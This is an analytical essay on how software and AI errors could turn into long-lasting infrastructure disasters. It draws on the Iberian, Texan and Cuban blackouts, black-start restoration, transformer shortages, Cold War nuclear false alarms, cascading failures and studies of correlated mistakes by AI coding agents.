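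No AI was involved, but this is the case that an AI agent could most easily repeat. The agent would need only maintenance access to a communications module and a reason to restart it, not control of a power station or a wrong idea about physics. One careless action caused a national blackout because the system already contained other people's mistakes. Simulations suggest that the southern part of the grid would have survived if all its safeguards had worked, but 1,450 MW of generation disconnected too early and the automatic load shedding partly failed.

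During the restart, several black-start plants failed to synchronise with the grid, and some regional control centres lost their control software, so operators could not see which lines were live. One of the largest transmission companies had no control software for three hours. Even so, 90 per cent of regulated demand, mostly homes and small businesses, was back after nine hours.

The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed because of a self-reinforcing rise in voltage, which had never before caused a European grid to collapse. Alternating current carries *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When their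 output dropped shortly after 12:32 on 28 April, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. The higher voltage made some plants disconnect, so even less reactive power was absorbed and the voltage rose further. Spain lost more than 2,500 MW of generation in roughly 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

Large coils called shunt reactors could have absorbed the excess reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand, and about 42 per cent of their capacity was disconnected at 12:32. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but made no difference, because disconnecting customers corrects falling frequency, not high voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that the panel's simulations showed that more heavy spinning generators would not have saved the grid, although some commentators blamed the low number of them.

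The panel found no single cause. Conventional plants also did too little to control voltage, in several cases apparently because their owners had left the manufacturer's default settings unchanged, and many protection devices acted too early. AI could spread that kind of weakness. If an AI tool recommended the same slightly wrong setting to hundreds of plant owners, each plant would run normally for years, then all of them would respond incorrectly at the same time when the setting mattered. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, which would probably have helped in April 2025 but also makes one more safeguard depend on software.

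Spain could draw on power from neighbouring countries to restart its grid. A line from France was carrying power again 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco after half an hour. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) described these links as the starting point of the Spanish restart, supplemented by black-start plants. Local black starts failed in six areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring power in from adjoining zones. The transmission grid was fully restored by about 04:00, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reported that 99.95 per cent of demand was being met by 07:00.

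Cuba has had to restart its grid far more often. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) lists three national blackouts in the second half of 2024 and two in 2025. In 2026 the country was also under a US oil blockade. A restart in July took more than 24 hours and followed the second collapse in less than a week, according to Jamaica Observer's *Cuba restores its electrical grid after blackout* (2026). In early August the grid collapsed twice within 48 hours, according to Castillo's *The Cuban Electric Company Announces Restoration of National Power Grid* (2026). On 18 September two lines from Matanzas failed one after the other and the whole island lost power again. Morales's *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026* (2026) counted eight total blackouts that year, while CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions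 without electricity* (2026) put the number at six or more.

*Power Restoration Efforts Progress After Cuba's Electrical System Collapse* (Mendoza, 2026) describes how Cuban engineers start with small local generators that supply essential services and then work outwards. They have restored the grid every time. But a grid with worn-out plants and little fuel has no reserve to absorb the next fault, so a restart may last only a day or two. Counting each blackout separately makes Cuba's experience look milder than it is.

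On the whole, these cases support the sceptics. Black-start plants failed in Chile, Spain and Portugal, and so did communications or control software, yet nearly everyone had power again within a day. The largest blackout on record, which hit some 600 million people in northern and eastern India in July 2012, also ended within a day. The main recent exception is Venezuela, whose grid was already in very poor repair. Its collapse in March 2019 lasted about a week in much of the country after repeated restart attempts failed. The record includes no total collapse of a large modern grid when conditions for restarting it were also bad.

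### Texas in February 2021

Texas came within minutes of a total grid collapse on 15 February 2021. During a severe freeze, power stations and gas wells iced up while demand for heating soared. Early that morning, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, protection settings would have allowed many more generators to disconnect, and the rest of the grid would probably have collapsed. ERCOT, the grid operator, prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers, eventually up to 20,000 MW of demand. Millions of homes lost power, some for days, but the grid kept running, so nobody had to attempt a black start.

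Texas might have struggled to restart its grid had it collapsed completely in February 2021. Daily Energy Insider's *FERC study looks at resources needed to recover from blackouts* reports that the official inquiry into the storm found that the freeze had put some of the state's black-start units out of action. That finding led to a study by FERC and its partners, who learned that ERCOT had verified its restart plan in simulations that assumed an uninterrupted supply of natural gas. Most of the state's black-start units burned gas, and gas supplies had failed during the storm. Texas also has only weak links to its neighbours' grids, so it could not have counted on the kind of help Spain got from France.

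The same thing happened on a larger scale in December 2022. More than 150 designated black-start units suffered outages during a storm that month, according to *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Together the units could generate about 19,000 MW, and about three-quarters of them ran on gas. A restart might still have been possible, because the outages didn't all happen at once and many other black-start units kept working. But the outages show that one storm can make a collapse more likely and recovery harder.

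Even without a freeze, restarting the whole Texas grid "could take multiple days to weeks", according to a Texas Border Business account of ERCOT's plan. The lower end of that range fits the historical cases, but none of them took weeks.

No software error caused the Texas emergency. But a grid under that much strain has almost no margin left, and a mistake that would be harmless in mild weather could cause a total collapse. In Texas, an AI forecast that underestimated the morning's demand, or an automatic controller that disconnected the wrong power plants, might have caused one.

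### What could turn days into weeks

A blackout is much more likely to last for weeks because every step has become slow than because a few steps have failed. A simple model illustrates this, although real restarts don't grow as smoothly. Suppose a restart begins with 100 MW and operators can double the amount of plant running every two hours. After eight doublings, or 16 hours, they have 25,600 MW, about what Spain was using before its blackout. A failed attempt that wastes four hours extends the restart to 20 hours. But if each doubling takes two days, because crews must drive to every substation and wait for fuel, the restart takes 16 days.

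Batteries are the most obvious source of delay, because a restart gets harder once they run out. Substations use them to operate circuit breakers and protective relays when the grid is dead, and many last roughly eight hours to a day. After that, a control room can't switch the substation remotely, and a crew has to bring a generator. Mobile phone masts often have only a few hours of battery power, and some have none. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, the transmission operators' own telephones kept working, but voice links failed at distribution companies and power stations. Power Magazine lists those failures among the reasons for delay.

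An AI error is unlikely to drain thousands of batteries directly. A faulty monitoring model could classify worn-out batteries as healthy at every site, though an ordinary discharge test would reveal their condition. The more serious possibility is an error that prevents a successful restart before the batteries run out. If each attempt takes four hours and has an even chance of working, and the attempts fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all six attempts in a day fail is one in 64. But if the same wrong setting in the control software causes every failure, further attempts will keep failing until the setting is corrected.

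An AI error could prolong a blackout most if it affected the control software, which operators use to see which lines are live and to open and close breakers remotely. Chile's restart slowed when some of this software was unavailable for a few hours. Software that keeps running but displays wrong information could be worse. If it shows a closed breaker as open, operators who rely on the display might black out an isolated section of the grid that they have just restarted.

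Some of this software also rarely runs under the conditions that would expose its faults. It normally handles one large grid whose frequency barely moves, but during a black start it has to handle several small islands with unsteady frequencies and many alarms at once. An AI-written change could work for years in normal operation and then fail during a black start, much as FirstEnergy's alarm program failed after millions of trouble-free hours. The backup control room may not help if it runs the same program, and neighbouring companies may have the same fault because a handful of vendors supply many utilities.

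Operators can get around a software fault by loading an older version or working without the software. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. But that attack affected only a few regional companies, and the rest of the national grid still had power. Restarting a dead national grid by hand would probably take days. It could plausibly take weeks if the fault is in the substation controllers and technicians have to visit and repair thousands of devices one by one, as they did with computers after the CrowdStrike failure.

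A blackout can cut off the fuel supply to gas-fired black-start units, because some of the compressors that move gas through pipelines need electricity. Of the 79 owners that answered a question about fuel from NERC's study team, 42 per cent had no firm contract for fuel or its transport. Roughly half of the units in the survey could burn a second fuel, usually oil. But only three of the eleven organisations that coordinate the eastern and western American grids required a minimum stock of backup fuel, typically enough for 12 to 16 hours. Most owners had not checked whether their oil supplier could deliver during a blackout. Owners in Texas told the earlier study team that their plants commonly burn backup oil faster than trucks can replace it.

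Many American planners assume that gas will keep flowing in the early hours of a restart. They may be right, since a blackout also stops many customers from using gas, and one pipeline company told NERC's team that 97 per cent of its mainline compressor stations run on gas and have their own backup power. But the team found no analysis that supported the assumption.

An AI error is unlikely to be the main cause of a fuel shortage, because it wouldn't freeze gas wells or blockade oil tankers, but it could contribute to one. A purchasing system that minimises the cost of stored fuel will tend to keep tanks low, because the reserve isn't needed on almost any day of the year. An error in the software that schedules pipeline flows could also reduce pressure across a region, though gas companies would normally have hours to notice.

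The last requirement is enough people who can do the work by hand. A black start relies on skills that operators almost never use, such as keeping the frequency steady in an isolated section of the grid while coordinating by telephone with a distant plant. Large utilities practise on simulators. Fewer engineers can set relays or start old turbines, and they can't be at every substation at once. A single AI error can't remove these skills, but if people gradually lost practice, the shortage would go unnoticed until the software failed and the work had to be done by hand.

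Any one of these problems would probably add hours or a few days to a blackout. A delay of weeks seems to require several together, but one can lead to another. A long blackout drains batteries, dead batteries cut off the control software's data about the grid, and crews without telephones take longer to arrange fuel deliveries. An AI error that both caused the collapse and slowed the restart would start this process in the first hour. Nothing like this has happened yet, and operators who kept a trustworthy copy of their software could stop the process early. But the quick recoveries in Chile and Spain are weak evidence of how a grid would recover without such a copy.

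### What tests and standards require

NERC's restoration standard, EOP-005-3, requires American transmission operators to write a restart plan that identifies their black-start units, cranking paths, voltage and frequency limits, and ways of reconnecting with neighbouring systems. Operators must test each black-start unit at least every three years and check the whole plan at least every five, by simulation, testing or the study of real events. The standard doesn't set a deadline for restoring power to customers or require a plan for restarting with control software that nobody trusts.

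The required tests are also narrow. An owner has to show that the unit can start without outside power and energise a *dead bus*, the unpowered metal bars that a substation's lines connect to. The tests don't cover energising the cranking path (the lines to the next plant) or starting that plant, which is where voltage and frequency become hard to control. FERC's study encouraged owners to extend the tests to these steps where they can. Owners can't rehearse a full restart because that would mean blacking out real customers.

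From 31 December 2026, Great Britain's national electricity operator must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. Companies involved in the restart must also keep their essential control systems and telephones working for 72 hours without outside power. Britain has never had a total shutdown, so confidence that it can meet these targets rests on models and partial tests. Still, the five-day target shows that planners who have studied the problem closely, and have every reason to prepare for a bad case, expect a restart to take days.

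The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout recommended 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks, and realistic black-start tests every three years. According to Digital Substation, the panel also wanted a new test after any significant change to a plant's voltage regulators or protection systems. This retesting matters more as AI speeds up software changes. A plant that passed its test in January may be running different code by March, and a three-year schedule alone would leave that code untested until the next scheduled test, unless a blackout came first.

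Backup fuel needs the same attention. Most American owners of dual-fuel units told NERC's team that they test starting on the primary fuel, and only a few had tried starting on the backup fuel. At least one unit can't start on oil and has to start on gas first.

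## Errors whose damage outlasts the fix

The sceptics' first premise, that machines survive a software failure, can be wrong in two ways. A wrong command or setting can break equipment that takes years to replace. Software can also release an existing hazard, such as the water behind a dam or a missile on alert, and correcting the program afterwards doesn't reverse the release.

### How protection stops a wrong command

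Most wrong commands break nothing, because grid equipment has protection that works independently of whatever issues the commands. A *protective relay* measures the current and voltage at the equipment and opens a circuit breaker if the readings are dangerous. The relay on a large transformer, for example, compares the current flowing in with the current flowing out, after allowing for the change in voltage. If the two don't match, there is a fault inside, and the relay disconnects the transformer in a fraction of a second. Because the relay responds to physical quantities, it works the same way whether a storm, a tired engineer or an AI scheduling program caused the trouble.

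*Mechanical interlocks* are cruder and harder to defeat. On many steam turbines, a spring-loaded bolt in the shaft flies outward if the turbine spins about 10 per cent above its rated speed, and trips a valve that shuts off the steam. In some substations, a switch needs a key that stays trapped until the neighbouring breaker is open. Neither device accepts commands, so software can't override it.

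Relays sometimes operate incorrectly. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, counts a *misoperation* whenever protection fails to perform as intended. According to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), the 2024 rate was 4.55 per cent, the lowest in five years, and incorrect settings caused 41 per cent of the cases. ReliabilityFirst, a similar body further east, recorded 133 misoperations in 1,843 protection operations that year, or 7.2 per cent. Misoperations often make a disturbance worse. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports that 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC counted in 2024 involved a misoperation.

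Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that by far the most common relay misoperation is an unnecessary trip, in which the relay disconnects equipment that was in no danger. Equipment breaks when a relay fails to act, but this is much rarer, and a backup relay normally disconnects the equipment instead.

If an AI tool spread one wrong setting to many relays, both the main relays and their backups could fail to protect equipment, but the equipment would break only as faults occurred. Suppose the error leaves 200 transformers unprotected, and each has a dangerous fault once every five years on average. The utility would lose about 40 a year, or one every nine days, and its engineers would presumably find the error after the first few. Losing dozens in a day would also require something that strains them all at once, such as an ice storm or the unsteady voltages of a black start.

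Slow damage is harder to notice. The paper insulation inside a transformer ages faster as it gets hotter, and for ordinary paper a standard engineering formula gives the relative rate as

ageing rate = 2^((T − 98) / 6)

where T is the temperature in °C of the hottest part of the winding. Each extra 6 °C doubles the rate. If an AI tool that sets loading limits underestimated this temperature by 12 °C, the insulation would age four times as fast, and a transformer that should last 40 years might last ten. The relays might never trip, because the load would stay below their limits. However, routine tests of the transformer's oil should reveal the ageing, and the utility would have years in which to run them.

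Protection is also less independent when it is itself software. Most new relays are small computers, and electronic speed sensors have replaced the mechanical bolt on many newer turbines. The best-known warning is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that relied on software for safety checks that earlier models had performed with hardware. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. Investigators later found one of its bugs in the older Therac-20, where independent circuits had stopped the beam and the bug had done nothing worse than blow fuses.

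### Accidental damage so far

Arnold and Toner tell a fictional story in which software ran turbines up and down until they broke. A similar accident happened at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in Siberia, where an automatic system adjusted the output of one turbine to balance the grid. Each large adjustment took the turbine through a range in which it vibrated badly, and fatigue had already cracked the bolts holding down its cover. On 17 August 2009 the bolts gave way. Water burst into the turbine hall, killed 75 people and damaged all ten generating units. Reconstruction took until 2014 and cost more than $1 billion.

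That was a serious incident by either measure, though poor maintenance was at least as much to blame as the control system. Other plants soon covered the region's demand. The physical damage stayed at one site, as it did in three other well-documented accidents:

- In December 2005, loose gauges at the Taum Sauk pumped-storage plant in Missouri gave readings below the true water level, so the pumps kept filling a reservoir that was already full. Backup sensors should have stopped them, but workers had mounted these higher than the lowest part of the wall. The reservoir overflowed and collapsed. Nobody died, and the plant reopened in 2010.
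- In May 2021, engineers at the Callide power station in Queensland were bringing a new battery charger into service when one unit lost the power supply for its controls and protection. The generator stayed connected to the grid for about half an hour with nothing able to disconnect it, and tore itself apart. Nearly half a million customers lost power that afternoon. They had it back within hours, but the unit took more than three years to return.
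- In September 2021, a smoke detection system at the Moss Landing battery plant in California released water at a lower smoke level than its designers had specified. The owner blamed an apparent programming error. Water leaked from the pipes onto the batteries and ruined about 7 per cent of them.

The Moss Landing case is the closest to a pure software error, and it cost the least of the four. In the other three, a control or switching mistake combined with a physical weakness or a missing safeguard. This suggests that a coding error alone seldom destroys a large machine. Nobody has recorded an accidental control error that wrecked equipment at dozens of sites at once, which is also somewhat reassuring. But most of this history comes from plants with their own settings and engineers, and a shared AI tool would make those plants more alike.

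### Losing one transformer or forty

Large transformers are the usual example of grid equipment that nobody can replace quickly. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, found in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) that waits had grown from months in 2020 to two to four years by 2024, and that one American factory had quoted five years. Power Magazine reported average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the transmission grid, based on a survey in the second quarter of 2025. *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (ESS News, May 2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

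Much of the wait for a transformer is time spent in a queue. The average wait in 2021 was only about 50 weeks, so building one normally takes no longer than that. After a disaster, a government could move urgent orders to the front, but dozens of them would soon fill the existing factories, and the government could not quickly build more.

Spares could cover a small loss. In a 2012 trial, American engineers moved a specially designed emergency transformer from St Louis to Houston and had it working within a week. Utilities rarely publish how many spares they hold, and a spare with the wrong voltage or dimensions may be useless at another site. Many American companies belong to a sharing pool called the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. Under its original 2006 rules, members have to sell their spares to a stricken company only after a terrorist attack and a presidential declaration of emergency.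 After an accident, members could still help voluntarily, but they might hesitate if they ran the same faulty software.

The harm depends heavily on how many transformers an error destroys. Suppose a region has 100 large transformers, needs 85 of them at the yearly peak, and has eight usable spares. If an error destroys five, nobody has to lose power, even before the spares arrive. If it destroys 40, the region has 68 after installing every spare, enough for only 80 per cent of peak demand. Customers would face rationing on the hottest or coldest days for a year or more, until new units arrived.

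This loss would be serious, but it wouldn't cause a blackout lasting years, because demand is below 80 per cent of its peak for most of the year and engineers could move transformers from less important sites. The effects would be worse if the losses fell on one city that depends on a few transformers. Central Auckland went about five weeks without normal power in 1998 after its four main supply cables failed one after another, and the crisis ended only when workers put up an emergency overhead line.

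### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

An error can also cause harm far greater than its direct damage if it triggers the use of a dangerous system. Nuclear forces are the extreme case. If a leader launched missiles because of a false alarm, the launch would be deliberate, but the disaster would still count as an accident because nobody intended the error that led to it.

Arnold and Toner also invent a story in which simulated data leak into a live feed. This had already happened at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow transferred its data to the live warning display. The same false attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the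 president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard in one call that 250 missiles were coming and in a second that 2,200 were. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. In a memo to Carter, preserved in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the warning false in less than six. Satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. But according to a later National Security Archive publication, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown had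 an interest in reassuring the president.

Brown also told Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because the test computer would no longer connect to the main system without advance warning. He may have been right about that computer, but seven months later a different fault produced more false alarms. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message with the number of missiles detected, normally 000, partly to check that the line was working. On 3 June 1980 a failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

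NORAD reported within about three minutes that its sensors had detected nothing, but the alert lasted roughly half an hour. Three days later, the false numbers reappeared while technicians were trying to reproduce the fault, and the crews went back to their bombers. Officers had direct data from some of the sensors and, by then, good reason to distrust the display, but they still followed the procedure for what it showed.

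In the Soviet case, the error came from the sensors themselves. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, and eventually five. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and reported a false alarm.

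Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Several higher command centres would also have assessed the warning. If they had believed it, the next step would probably have been a preliminary command, which Chatham House explains would have prepared the command system to receive a launch order. Soviet leaders planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on their own territory.

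In all these cases, people stopped the error because they had something to check it against and enough time to do so. The Americans had working satellites and radars, while Petrov had only his understanding of how a war would begin. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive, but a system watching for submarine launches near the American coast gave only three to seven minutes. Even the six minutes in Brown's account could have used up nearly all of that time.

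The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials drew too much comfort from these episodes. If a false alarm had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or come during a crisis, officers might have believed it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought that plans for launching under attack had weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack before responding. Both objections seem right. The record is good evidence that the checks could catch a false alarm in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that they would work in a crisis.

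### AI in nuclear warning and command

Governments have responded to AI mainly by promising to keep people in charge. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements, the most recent of which are:

| State | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| China | November 2025 | Humans must bear ultimate responsibility, with all relevant weapons under human control |
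| India | February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| United States | May 2026 | A human stays "in the loop" in all cases, for both informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role |
| France | 2026 | Restates a 2022 commitment, made jointly with Britain and the United States, to human control |

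Pakistan supports the principle too, but the list has no pledge from Israel or North Korea. The Arms Control Association adds that the states have not agreed on definitions or limits for using AI in nuclear operations, and that the major powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject with broad support, according to Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). In the resolution, the Assembly expressed concern that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control and oversight. Meanwhile, wider arms control has weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, though it reports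 more room for agreement on AI than on most nuclear questions.

A promise that a human will decide would not have prevented any of the Cold War alarms, since humans were deciding then too. The information those humans have matters more. In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare a suspicious display with separate reports from satellites and radars. If an AI system merged those reports into one assessment, a single error could affect everything the officers saw, and they might have nothing independent to check it against. The American pledge includes the word "informing" the president, but a person who passes on an assessment without being able to question it would satisfy that wording.

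AI could also make false alarms rarer. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise that a sensor is faulty. A fairly simple program might have noticed in 1980 that the digits in the missile counts were all twos and zeros. The 1983 false alarm, caused by sunlight, would have been harder to catch, because the satellite system was new and had little record of such reflections for a model to learn from.

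The extent of AI's integration into nuclear systems is partly secret. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* states that this integration is happening without frameworks for managing it under way. The clearest public example comes from missile defence, which differs from nuclear command but also depends on identifying missiles correctly. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes a search for AI that can sort out the confusion of missile defence.

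European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes a more demanding standard than having a human in the loop. Under it, leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Time is the hardest of these to provide, because it depends more on military plans than on software. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* therefore recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would help against a false alarm from any source, including a faulty computer chip.

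### Where repair time sets the ceiling

For power grids, factories and most other infrastructure, the loss from broken equipment is roughly the service lost per day multiplied by the days until repair. Transformers and turbines can take years to repair or replace, compared with days for a crashed computer, but the loss still has a limit, which utilities can lower by stocking spares and keeping some protection mechanical.

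A quick repair does not limit the harm when the machinery holds back something deadly. At a dam or chemical plant, the worst loss depends on how much is stored and how many people live within reach. The Bhopal gas leak reached the scale of a national catastrophe from a single site. The failure of the Banqiao dam in China during a typhoon in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people. Software caused neither disaster, and at most such sites physical barriers would also have to fail. But a control error that got past those barriers could kill as many people as a failure with any other cause.

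Only nuclear forces could turn one false message into a global catastrophe. The United States and Russia keep roughly 2,000 warheads ready to launch at short notice. If a false message triggered a launch, the number of deaths would depend on how many warheads were launched and where they landed, not on how quickly someone replaced the faulty chip.

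## How one error can stop many sectors at once

An ordinary engineering error is more likely to become a disaster by stopping many services at once than by launching a missile or emptying a reservoir. A country can usually manage without email, flights or card payments for a day, because people switch to whatever still works. If telephones, banks and power all fail together, people have far fewer alternatives, and each repair takes longer.

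Services can fail together in three ways. In a *cascade*, one failure causes another, as when a blackout stops the pumps that supply a city's water. In a *common-cause failure*, several parts fail because they share a flaw, a supplier or an update, as when a faulty update crashed computers running CrowdStrike's sensor in 2024. Unrelated failures can also happen in the same week. Engineers need to know which kind they face, because a barrier between two systems can stop a cascade but won't help if both systems already have the same bug.

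### Cascades

Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly gave the standard account of how infrastructures depend on each other in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001). They distinguished four kinds of dependence:

- *Physical*: one system uses what another produces, as a power station burns gas from a pipeline.
- *Cyber*: one system needs information that another carries, as a grid control room needs a data network.
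- *Geographic*: two systems are close enough for one local event to damage both, such as a flood in a tunnel that holds power and telephone cables.
- *Logical*: the link runs through human decisions, markets or rules, as when trouble at one bank makes another bank's customers withdraw their money.

A software error usually starts on the cyber side, but its effects can spread through the other links. If a control program wrongly shuts down a power station, pipeline compressors may lose electricity, and other stations may then run short of gas. Rinaldi and colleagues also described *escalating* failures, in which one disruption makes an unrelated one worse or longer. For example, a telephone outage can slow down the crews restarting the grid after a blackout. Escalation may contribute more to the largest losses than the original cascade does, because it makes an outage last longer.

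In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues showed mathematically why mutual dependence can be dangerous. Their model has two networks, which could represent power stations and the communication centres that control them. Each station is paired with one centre, and if either fails, so does the other. A station or centre also fails if it is cut off from the largest surviving cluster in its own network. When some stations are removed at random, their partner centres fail, which cuts other centres off from the largest cluster. The stations paired with those centres then fail too, and this continues until nothing more breaks.

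If the connections within each network are random, the share P of each network that survives satisfies

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

where p is the share left after the first removal and k is the average number of connections per station or centre. The bracket is squared because a station and its partner must both belong to the main cluster of their networks. For a single network, the same formula applies without the square.

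With k = 4, a single network keeps a main cluster until 75 per cent of the network has been removed, and the cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. Because of the square, the linked pair collapses when only 39 per cent has been removed, and the working share of each network drops abruptly from about 31 per cent to almost none.

Buldyrev and colleagues offered the 2003 Italian blackout as a real example, but real grids differ from their model in important ways. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines according to physical laws, so the next overload may be far from the first fault. A power station that loses contact with its control centre usually keeps running. A section cut off from the main grid can sometimes keep running on its own, whereas in the model it always fails.

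These omissions can reverse the result. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), by Mert Korkali and colleagues, compared a model of this kind with more detailed simulations of power and communication systems. Closer links between the two systems made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case, because operators could use the information to halt a cascade. Buldyrev's model is therefore good evidence that mutual dependence can cause a sudden collapse with little warning, but we can infer almost nothing about a particular grid from its thresholds.

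The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar worry by studying accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems have so many hidden interactions that nobody can foresee how small faults will combine. If such a system is also *tightly coupled*, meaning that each step quickly triggers the next, the effects spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought the system's design made them inevitable, even if rare. He also warned that extra safety devices add more interactions.

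Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that well-trained organisations can run such systems for decades with very few accidents. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a long safe record can't refute it. It is more useful for understanding what a bad accident will look like than for forecasting one. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply the theory to AI in infrastructure. They expect an AI failure to spread mainly through electricity and information networks, and they doubt that AI systems will cope well with crises unlike anything in their training data.

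### Common causes

A backup helps only if it keeps working when the main system fails. Suppose a control centre has two systems, each with a 0.001 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But if 5 per cent of each system's failures come from something that disables both, such as a bad update, the chance that both fail is about 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is fifty times higher.

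The actual difference is even larger, because two unrelated failures in the same year will probably happen months apart, so the working system can cover for the failed one. A shared cause tends to disable both on the same day.

Reliability engineers call the 5 per cent share the *beta factor*. It limits how much safety an operator can gain by adding copies. With three independent systems, the chance of losing all of them would fall to one in a billion, but if the same bad update can reach all three, the chance stays at about one in 20,000. Making each system more reliable may not help either. If AI tools made each system ten times as reliable but raised the shared portion of its failures from 5 to 50 per cent, joint failures would be about as common as before (0.5 × 0.0001, or one in 20,000). The operator would see 90 per cent fewer breakdowns and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that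 joint failures had become less likely too.

If 50 utilities each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious software failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is below one in a billion. But if a fifth of each utility's failures come from a product that all 50 use, all of them fail together about once in 500 years. Each utility still fails once a century on average, so its own record doesn't show the greater risk of simultaneous failure.

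### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before AI wrote code. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method is fully effective only if the teams make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. All 27 were right more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together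 on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests.

Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs, and many of these shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not once a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may catch unusual mistakes but miss the ones that many people make.

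The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that other applications might give different results. Supporters of the method still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had misdescribed their work. They had claimed only that the method was less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was worthless.

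Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence between failures at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. At one failure per billion hours, a single machine would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, giving the same specification to AI coding agents. The agent software, model and programming language varied, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake concerned the smallest circle that can enclose three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through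 all three, which is sometimes larger. Models from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

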